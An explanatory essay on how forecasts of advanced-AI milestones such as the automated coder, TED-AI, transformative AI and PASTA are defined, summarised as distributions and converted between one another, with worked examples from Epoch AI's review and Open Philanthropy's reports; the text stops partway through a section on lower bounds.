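# Converting AI forecasts between differently defined milestones

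## What is being converted: milestones, dates and gaps

Forecasters of advanced AI predict dates for different events. Some predict when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. Others predict when AI will match experts at every kind of intellectual work, when machines will be able to do all jobs, or when the world economy will be growing by 30% a year. A milestone is the event being forecast, as the forecaster defines it. Conversion means deriving a forecast for one milestone from a forecast for another.

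Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has given dates for two milestones. The first is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in January 2026 Lifland gave a 50% chance that TED-AI would exist by January 2035. The second is the automated coder (AC), AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Lifland's date for AC as early 2032. "Lifland's date" could therefore mean either of two dates three years apart. A second forecaster who named 2033 for TED-AI would seem to expect slower progress than Lifland when compared with the AC date,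 but faster progress when compared with the TED-AI date. Only the comparison with the TED-AI date is valid, because both forecasts are then for the same milestone.

Which of two forecasters gives the earlier date can depend on the milestone. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter had an earlier date than Lifland for the automated coder but a later one for TED-AI.

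Forecasts are converted both to compare forecasters and to pool their estimates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists other people's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people): 2047 and 2116 from one survey of AI researchers, 2030 from an aggregate of forecasting sites, and 2050 from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. These dates are for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of any of them. The AI Futures Project now mostly uses narrower terms than "AGI".

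The remaining reason is planning. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six things people may mean by "time until". They include the development of a system with given abilities, an impact on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A date for visible effects on the physical world is little help to a government that wants a treaty in place before the point of no return, because those effects may come later.

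### Three kinds of milestone

Most published milestones concern what a system can do. Their definitions are more exact than their short names suggest, and the details matter when converting a forecast from one milestone to another.

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as a system that, if placed in a present-day AI company with 5% of the company's computing power, could get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without AI. The superhuman coder (SC), the headline milestone of the group's earlier forecast, is somewhat more demanding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that 5% of the company's computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as the company has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an automated coder that also matches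 the top human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

TED-AI covers jobs outside AI companies too. In the group's model, it is a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once. Superintelligence (ASI) must do the same jobs much better, with a lead over the best human that is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

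Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, could do any task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once the same is true of any occupation. Both terms include physical work, so a robot surgeon counts for HLMI and FAOL but not for TED-AI. FAOL doesn't require anybody to lose a job, since the researchers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Another capability milestone is PASTA, a term from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

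Adoption milestones concern the work that people actually hand over to AI. Mowshowitz's list has one, the time when AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D) and humans are functionally out of the loop. Inside an AI company, adoption may closely follow capability because the same firm builds the system and uses it. The evaluation group METR treats the two almost interchangeably. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts a share of work but interprets the result as a prediction of when an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. In a hospital or a court, AI could be capable of the work years before it is used.

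Economic milestones concern what happens to output and living standards. The simplest is explosive growth, in which the world economy grows faster than a stated rate, often 30% a year. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined less precisely. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He illustrates the size of such a change with six historical measures of human empowerment and well-being, but names no growth rate. He also suggests in a footnote that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, well before most of them had happened, and that AI's effects might be "locked in" early in the same way. Two people could therefore agree on the whole course of events but disagree by decades about when TAI arrives, if one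 dates it to the locking-in and the other to the boom itself.

### A forecast is a distribution over dates

A forecast given as a single year summarizes the forecaster's probability distribution over possible dates. The cumulative probability at a date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then, so it never falls as the date moves later. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for the automated coder that show what the median leaves out.

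| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by five months at the 10% mark, by a little over two years at the median and by forty years at the 90% mark. Lifland's distribution is also lopsided, with less than three years between the 10% date and the median and more than forty between the median and the 90% date. Moving only the median from one milestone to another says nothing about what becomes of that long tail. (These numbers are already old. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, would likely arrive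 in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.)

Forecasters also summarise distributions with statistics other than the median. The modal year is the most likely year, and it usually falls before the median when the distribution has a long right tail. Modellers may also report the date their model gives when every input is set to its median value. This can differ noticeably from the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with a new date computed from median inputs, and had reported the difference as a change of mind. Part of that difference came from the change of statistic.

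Two forecasts for the same milestone can also need an adjustment because they assume different conditions. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its written materials were based on one assumption, and some of its authors had made the opposite one. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

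### The gap between two dates

Suppose somebody has a forecast for milestone A and wants one for milestone B. The two dates stand in a simple relation:

date of B = date of A + gap

All three terms are uncertain. To find the probability that B has arrived by year *t*, one goes through every year *a* in which A might arrive, multiplies the probability of that year by the probability that the gap is short enough, and adds up the results:

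P(B by *t*) = Σ P(A in year *a*) × P(gap ≤ *t* − *a*, given A in year *a*)

The condition "given A in year *a*" matters because the gap may depend on when A arrives. In a simple example, A is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2036, and the gap is equally likely to be one year or five. If the gap is independent of A's date, B arrives in 2029, 2033, 2037 or 2041 with a 25% probability for each, so the chance of B by 2030 is 25%. If an early A always brings the short gap, that chance is 50%. If an early A always brings the long gap, it is zero. The forecast for A and the overall spread of gaps are the same in all three cases.

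Whether real gaps behave like this is disputed. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, early arrival and fast subsequent progress tend to go together. The model measures how quickly AI research, once fully automated, would speed itself up through better research taste alone. This acceleration is at least as strong as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes the link partly to inputs that strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the milestone, and partly to correlations that the modellers added by hand. Kokotajlo doubts the result and suggests that a late arrival could instead be followed by extremely fast progress, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then. Both views are plausible, and there is very little evidence yet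 for either.

The length of the gap is also a matter of judgement. Forecasters often call the wait for a first milestone "timelines" and the period from then until much stronger AI "takeoff". In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that takeoff from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland gave higher chances because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. In the January dates, Lifland also shortened the gap between automated coder and TED-AI, placing the first about a year and a half later than the model did and the second about a year and a half earlier. This brings the two medians about three years closer together. Halstead made a cruder adjustment in August 2026. Each simulation capped the gap between automated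 coder and TED-AI at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal chances of all four, and had a 25% chance of imposing a six-month minimum.

A gap can also be negative. Lifland and Jurkovic ruled this out in their 2025 forecast by making each milestone strictly harder than the one before. Milestones from different authors may be reached in either order. The world economy might reach 30% growth while a few occupations still cannot be automated, or every occupation might be automatable in principle while growth stays ordinary. Even the automated coder and TED-AI are not strictly ordered if their definitions are taken literally, since the 5% of remote jobs that TED-AI may fail at could include the few thousand at AI companies. That seems unlikely, but a formula that allows only positive gaps gives it a probability of zero.

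### Where the link comes from

Converting a forecast for milestone A into one for milestone B requires a bridging assumption, an added claim that connects the two. The simplest is a fixed interval. In April 2025, for example, Lifland started with a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder and added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI, defined as TED-AI.

If reaching one milestone implies reaching another, a forecast for one limits the forecast for the other, even without an estimate of the gap between them. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition also an automated coder, so the probability of having a superhuman AI researcher by a given date cannot exceed the probability of having an automated coder by that date, provided both forecasts rest on the same beliefs and conditions.

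Paired questions let respondents decide how one milestone relates to another. For example, the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave forecasts of AGI, AI's impact on society by 2040, and progress on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate.

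With a shared scale, the forecaster picks a measure such as the time horizon, decides what level each milestone requires, and projects when AI will reach each level. With a modelled interval, the forecaster estimates or simulates the steps between the milestones, as the AI Futures Project does between automated coder and TED-AI. Economic models link capability to growth by calculating output over time from assumptions about how much work machines can do and how fast firms let them do it.

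## Putting published forecasts into one table

The simplest way to compare forecasts for different milestones is to list them in one table and average them. Reviewers have done this since at least 2012. The most fully explained example is a January 2023 literature review by the research group Epoch AI. Its inputs predate GPT-4, so its dates are now only of historical interest, but it sets out each choice a reviewer has to make.

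### From ten forecasts to two averages

Epoch AI collected five forecasts from explicit models and five based on the judgement of individuals or groups. The forecasts gave probabilities for different years, so Epoch AI first converted them to one format: the chance of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the dates at which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Where a forecast lacked one of these numbers, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used for waiting times, to the available numbers and read the missing one off the curve. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so two known points are enough to determine it.

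Filling gaps this way can attribute beliefs to a forecaster who never expressed them. Karnofsky gave transformative AI (TAI) a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures but not the 2036 one. The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030, so its probability for 2036 is above 24%. That is consistent with "more than 10%", but few people would describe such a probability that way. Epoch AI warned that it expected the curve to miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs.

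Fitting curves also changed forecasts that had already been published. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, had published its own aggregate forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes it as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. For Epoch AI's review, David Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecast, combined the curves and got 28%, 59% and 89% for the same years. Both aggregates used the same answers from the forecasters, but the chance of no AGI by 2100 fell from 19% to 11%.

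Eight members of Epoch AI's staff then weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted them. They judged models by how likely the assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated the forecaster was likely to be. The table shows the average weights and what each forecast was actually about.

| Forecast | Event or condition forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median date | Weight |
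|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Enough affordable computing power to train TAI | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Success of AI research, treated as a series of trials | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | Completion of the discoveries that AI requires | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Feasible simulation of an entire human brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
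| Phase transitions | The next much more productive form of economy | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| **Average of models** | | **27%** | **2089** | |
| *Judgements* | | | | |
| Survey of AI researchers (2022) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | Passing a demanding Turing test | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
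| Cotra's personal forecast (2022) | TAI | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | TAI | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| **Average of judgements** | | **57%** | **2045** | |

For the models, Epoch AI took a weighted linear average. It justified this by splitting the probability of TAI according to which model's assumptions are true:

P(TAI) = P(assumptions 1) × P(TAI | assumptions 1) + … + P(assumptions 5) × P(TAI | assumptions 5)

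The staff weights stand in for the probabilities of the assumptions. Strictly, the formula requires that exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true, which is doubtful. With the rounded entries for 2050, the sum is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% ≈ 29%

The published average is 27%. Epoch AI averaged the fitted curves rather than the rounded entries, which may explain the difference. The calculation here therefore illustrates the method but does not reproduce the published result.

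Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds for the judgements. This method converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back into a probability. For 2050, the rounded entries give odds of about 1.34 to 1, or 57%, which matches the published figure. Epoch AI preferred this method for judgements because each forecaster had already tried to take all the evidence into account, whereas a model's probability holds only under that model's assumptions.

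The average of the models depends heavily on the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave them 0.14. Using the rounded entries, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 41% with the first staff member's weights and 16% with the second's. Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method matters even more. For 2050, the linear average gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds would give 24%. The combined curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so even this five-point difference can shift the date when it reaches a given probability by about nine years.

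### One column for unlike milestones

These steps put all the forecasts in the same format but don't change their milestones. Epoch AI entered every forecast in a column headed "TAI/AGI". In effect, its bridging assumption was that the gap between any two of these milestones is zero.

Sufficiently cheap emulations of human brains would transform the economy, but another kind of AI could do so earlier. The brain emulation model's probability of cheap emulation by 2050 is therefore a lower bound on the probability of TAI by 2050. Epoch AI similarly suggested in its notes that the model might give a latest date for TAI if other methods fail, but it still averaged the model's 25% with the other entries as if it were an estimate of TAI itself. This has little effect on the average because the model's weight is only 0.03. Even replacing the 25% with 100% would raise the average by little more than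 two percentage points.

The phase-transition model has a larger weight and a looser connection to AI. It estimates how many times output will double before the next shift to a much more productive form of economy, based on the history of such shifts. Turning this into a forecast of TAI also requires the probability that AI will cause that shift, or that the shift will soon lead to AI. Epoch AI noted that such an assumption is needed, but the table has no separate entry for it.

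The judgements have the same problem. Samotsvety forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human who is in the top 5% and has access to experts. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also covers physical tasks. Samotsvety's median is 16 years earlier, and some of that difference may come from the easier milestone, but the table cannot show how much. Cotra appears twice, and the 2022 forecast is earlier partly because it used a lower threshold for what counts as TAI.

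Epoch AI advised readers to take the aggregates with "an extra pinch of salt" because the forecasts were for slightly different things. This caveat understates the problem for the linear average, which gives a probability of TAI only if each term is itself a probability of TAI. If a term is the probability of something else, better weights or curves won't fix that.

### How other reviewers treat unlike definitions

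*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 predictions, many of them loose public statements. Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data* describes how he converted each one into a "median date for human level AGI". He replaced a range with its midpoint and kept a year with a stated 50% chance unchanged. If a prediction was only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used its date without correction, because the list contained few of either and roughly equal numbers of both. The errors might cancel in the average if partial AI came about as long before human-level AGI as superintelligent AI came after it, but the date for each of those predictions would still be wrong.

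The research group AI Impacts later revised the data into the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which contains 65 entries. The group added a few predictions but removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and some statements that did not seem to be about general AI. Excluding such statements is a stricter rule than Armstrong's, but it leaves a smaller sample.

AI Impacts also replaced the single "median" with two dates: the earliest at which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to have arrived, and the latest at which it implies that AI is less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The group pointed out that Armstrong's rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The AI Impacts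 rule can also mislead, because somebody who expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060 is recorded as predicting it for 2060.

This recoding moved the median prediction by several years. Under Armstrong and Sotala's interpretation, the median was 2030 both before and after AI Impacts added and removed entries. Under AI Impacts' interpretation, it was 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "less likely than not". The shift therefore came from how AI Impacts interpreted the statements.

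AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated 2024) uses a simpler rule for surveys, treating "a few slightly different meanings" of human-level AI as one. Under this rule, the median dates from twelve surveys range from 2035 to 2074. People who pool definitions this way usually argue that AI meeting any of them would soon transform society, so the differences hardly matter. This argument was more persuasive when most forecasts were decades away. When forecasters expect a milestone within two or three years, a gap of one or two years between definitions can be as long as the wait.

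Later reviewers have tried to make the differences more visible. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview with figures up to February 2026, restates the views of five groups as the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance. The careers organisation puts a definition beside each date:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Definition listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
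| AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | Better than humans at all tasks |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic manipulation |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | Same as Metaculus |

The last two labels are unreliable. Samotsvety's target was the Turing test described above, with no robotics. The superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, took part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar quotes the tournament's question about advanced AI, which required passing a two-hour Turing test, broad factual knowledge, interview-level programming and learning one Atari game, but not robotic manipulation. The number of respondents suggests that the 2047 date came from this question. If it did, the 18 years between Samotsvety and the superforecasters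 reflect a difference in milestone as well as in opinion.

Hadshar's own table is more cautious. It groups forecasts by year but keeps each milestone's original name, so "Bostrom affirms AGI", "Advanced AI" and "Compute required for TAI attainable" have separate columns. It also marks three older surveys as only approximately about HLMI and puts exact definitions in notes. Hadshar does not average across the columns. This makes the table less helpful to readers who want a single date, but it also makes them less likely to confuse the milestones.

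The forecasting company FutureSearch goes back to a common definition in its 2026 tracker, *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* The definition is that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. The tracker charts 15 forecasters, including company heads, independent researchers and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch admits that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, and says it included everyone whose own definition seemed close enough to be informative.

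The chart is more reliable for following one forecaster over time than for comparing two. If a forecaster keeps the same private definition, a move to an earlier date is a real change even when that definition differs from the chart's. FutureSearch found that everybody who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. That finding holds even if the forecasters disagree a good deal about what AGI means, but such disagreement makes the ranking of the 15 people unreliable.

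Even one person's series of forecasts can mix milestones. The AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians. Kokotajlo's November 2020 entry is a 50% chance of passing the point of no return by 2030, while his November 2023 entry is a median of 2027 for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2021 entry, 2060, is for transformative AI (TAI). On a line graph, these differences in milestone look like changes of mind about one event.

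The forecasting site Metaculus has experimented with indexes that combine forecasts on related questions into a score from −100 to 100. An index's creator chooses each question's weight and whether a "yes" should raise or lower the score. An index of readiness for AGI can include quite different events without treating them as the same event, but its score cannot be converted into a year for any of them.

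### Changing the summary statistic

Two forecasts for the same milestone can be hard to compare if one gives a mode and the other a median. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected newspaper reports that had compared a mode with a median. Some reports had also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's parameters. Measured consistently, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years.

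The error persisted after the correction. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved the median from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until early 2025, but the group's history of it does not include 2034. The median actually moved from 2027 to December 2030, about half the reported seven years. By October, Kokotajlo had also twice moved the date for the automated coder earlier, in April and August.

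Nobody can derive a median from a mode without knowing the shape of the distribution. Suppose the waiting time follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

mode = median × e^(−σ²)

With a median wait of six years, the most likely moment is 4.7 years away if σ is 0.5 and 2.2 years away if σ is 1. A forecaster who becomes less certain but keeps the same median would therefore report an earlier modal year.

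Setting every input of a model to its median can give a date far from the model's median forecast, as the brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review shows. In that model, emulation arrives only once computing power, funding, brain scans and enough neuroscience are all in place, and the four arrival dates are independent. If each had a median of 2050, setting every input to its median would give 2050 for emulation. But the chance that all four had arrived by then would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the model's median would be much later. In models with other structures, using median inputs can give a date that is too late.

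Sometimes the only surviving number is a probability for one year. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 on Metaculus. The AI Futures Project reads this as "maybe" a median of about 2070. The simplest way to check such a reading is to assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year, provided that AI hasn't arrived already. If *p* is the probability of arrival within *T* years, then

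median wait = *T* × ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.30 and *T* = 22, the median wait is about 43 years, which gives 2061. If instead the cumulative probability rose by the same number of percentage points each year, the median would be about 2055. A median of 2070 implies that the yearly chance declines, either after 2040 or earlier. Kokotajlo may have believed this, but the 30% figure is not enough to confirm it.

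The project also converts Kokotajlo's early-2020 forecast, a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, to a median of about 2050. The constant-chance formula gives 2047, so the assumed shape of the curve matters less here. The known probability is closer to 50%, which leaves less of the curve to guess. 80,000 Hours likewise took little risk in inferring a 25% chance by about 2029 from Samotsvety's 28% by 2030, because the two probabilities are close.

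Forecasts that give only a year add a smaller uncertainty. The AI Futures Project plots "2030" as the middle of that year if nothing more specific is given. Kokotajlo's November 2025 forecast of "around 2030" and January 2026 forecast of December 2030 therefore appear about five months apart on its graph, though Kokotajlo may not have changed the forecast.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

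Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A planner may want the unconditional probability, which allows for the possibility that companies or governments slow it down. The conversion requires two additional judgements, the chance of a slowdown and its effect:

P(arrival by *t*) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by *t* | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival by *t* | slowdown)

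In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who thinks that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and that any slowdown would delay TED-AI beyond 2027, would multiply the range by 0.8 to get 28–52%. The adjustment matters in practice because the same post urges the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

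That multiplication is valid only if a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly. A slowdown may be more likely when progress is fast, because fast progress causes alarm. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a slowdown would occur in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. Suppose also that without a slowdown, TED-AI would arrive before 2028 in every fast case and no slow case. If nobody ever slowed development, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 would be 50%. The chance of avoiding a slowdown is 75%, so multiplication gives 37.5%. The correct answer is 25%, because TED-AI arrives before 2028 only in the half of the fast cases without a slowdown.

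The example also shows that "assuming no slowdown" has two meanings. It can mean that nobody slows development in any of the cases, which gives a forecast of 50%. It can also mean counting only the cases in which no slowdown occurs, which excludes many of the fast cases and gives a forecast of one in three. The AI Futures Project's phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" fits the first meaning better, but the formula above requires the second.

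A forecaster's date can also move because the forecast's condition changed, even if their views about AI did not. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his median was November 2027, after the group had improved its model and settled on the full-speed condition. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming full speed, so the new condition should not have changed their dates. For anyone who had been allowing for slowdowns, it would have made the date earlier even without new evidence about AI.

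## Reconciling Open Philanthropy's reports of 2020 and 2021

Epoch AI put forecasts for different milestones in one column, which treated the gaps between the milestones as zero. Karnofsky had faced the same problem in September 2021 and made a weaker assumption. He wanted to estimate when PASTA, AI that can automate scientific and technological research, would arrive. Much of his evidence came from reports by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, but none of these reports forecast PASTA itself. Karnofsky assumed only that the milestones they did forecast were at least as demanding as PASTA. If so, the reports' probabilities might be too low for PASTA but could not be too high.

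Open Philanthropy did not intend the reports to form a single forecast. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* comes with a note that the organisation has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree.

### What each report forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" forecast transformative AI (TAI). Cotra explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), that the term should capture what matters about AGI, its effect on the world, without specifying what the software looks like. She defined TAI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The threshold in the written report is growth of 20–30% a year if people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable.

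Cotra based her forecast on when somebody could afford to train a "virtual human", rather than on a model of that growth. A virtual human is a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as the worker. She judged that this would be enough for TAI and that something far less capable would not be. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of roughly that ability, using the human brain as a guide to its size, and projected when somebody could pay for it. She used that date as a proxy for the date of TAI. Cotra acknowledged that TAI could come sooner if a group of specialised programs transformed the economy before any single model could, or later if developers lacked the data or the training environments.

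Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The method ignores how AI works and treats past research as a series of failed attempts. In the simplest version, every year since 1956 is one attempt. If the chance of success on the first attempt was 1/*X*, and *N* attempts have failed, then

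P(AGI within *n* more years) = *n* / (*N* + *n* + *X* − 1)

With 64 failures by 2020 and *X* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The definition of AGI affects the result only through *X*. A forecast for an easier milestone would need a smaller *X*, and *X* = 100 gives 9%. Davidson also counted attempts by researcher-years and by computing power, and allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The central estimate for 2036 was then 8%, with a plausible range of 1–18%.

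The third report models the economy, and its equations don't include AI. David Roodman, in an essay published by Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Growth has sped up as the economy has become larger, and the fitted model extrapolates this trend until output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman called this impossible. The more useful result is the first year in which growth exceeds 30%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the model's median for that year as 2043, with an 80% interval from 2034 to 2065.

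Davidson did not forecast a date of his own in his growth report. He concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible, though far from certain, and he thought stagnation was plausible too.

| Report | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Affordable training of AI that could raise growth to 20–30% a year | 18% by 2036, 50% by about 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Davidson (March 2021) | AGI at no more than human cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
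| Roodman (2020) | First year of world growth above 30% | Median 2043 |
| Davidson (June 2021) | World growth above 30% at some time before 2100 | Plausible but far from certain |

### How Cotra's definition leaves out adoption

Cotra's condition, "if used everywhere it would be profitable", makes TAI a capability milestone, although its threshold is a growth rate. Suppose that suitable AI exists in 2035 but firms, hospitals and governments take another 15 years to put it to use. Growth might stay near 3% until well into the 2040s, yet TAI would have arrived in 2035, because the definition depends on how fast the economy would grow with full use. The wording leaves unclear whether full use includes applications that would be profitable if they were legal, such as AI doctors in a country that bans them.

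Davidson dropped the condition when he restated Cotra's definition in the growth report, describing TAI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year. He then reasoned that strong evidence for growth of about 3% until 2100 would rule out TAI this century. That follows from the shortened definition but not from Cotra's, because growth could also be slow if people had TAI but made little use of it. The slip doesn't affect Davidson's conclusion, since he found no strong reason to expect slow growth.

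A conversion in the other direction has the same problem. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, starts from Cotra's remark that the economy would more than double within four years of TAI. It measures Roodman's graph with a ruler, finds a doubling between 2037 and 2040 on the median path, and so dates TAI to about 2037. This date assumes that AI causes the acceleration and that adoption is immediate. If adoption takes five years, the same graph puts TAI in about 2032. The post presents the conversion as an exercise done out of curiosity and advises against using the result as a forecast.

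The choice between 20% and 30% also matters. On the smooth curve that Roodman drew through the data, output is $500 trillion in 2037 and about $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two points imply that

growth rate ≈ 1.8 / (2047 − year)

which reaches 20% in 2038 and 30% in 2041. Three years is not much for a curve that covers 12,000 years, but it is as long as some of the gaps that forecasters now argue about. The formula also gives growth of more than 6% for 2019. World output had in fact taken 19 years to double, which is less than 4% a year, so the curve was already running well ahead of the economy when Roodman drew it.

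### Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set the reports beside an earlier survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which had asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Three of his sources gave probabilities by date:

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
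| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| **Karnofsky's conclusion** | **over 10%** | **about 50%** | **about two-thirds** |

Karnofsky gave no weights, but the layout of the table suggests how he used the sources. Only the survey and biological anchors appear as probability estimates for TAI. He listed Davidson's two reports and Roodman's under the "burden of proof", meaning they helped him decide whether such a claim was too extraordinary to take seriously. This explains why Davidson's low figures had so little effect. Weighting the three rows equally would give a little under 40% for 2060, about ten points below Karnofsky's conclusion.

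The entry for Roodman, "2043–2065", matches the median and the upper end of the interval that Davidson reported. It looks like a range but omits the lower end, 2034, so a reader would mistake the model's median for its earliest estimate.

In a footnote on the different milestones, Karnofsky wrote that the table simplifies matters by presenting a single set of probabilities, all of which refer to something at least as capable as PASTA. These probabilities should therefore be underestimates for PASTA, though he did not think this "a major issue".

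### Lower bounds for PASTA

Let B be a milestone that no AI could reach without also being PASTA. B cannot then arrive before PASTA, so for every date *t*

P(PASTA by *t*) ≥ P(B by *t*)

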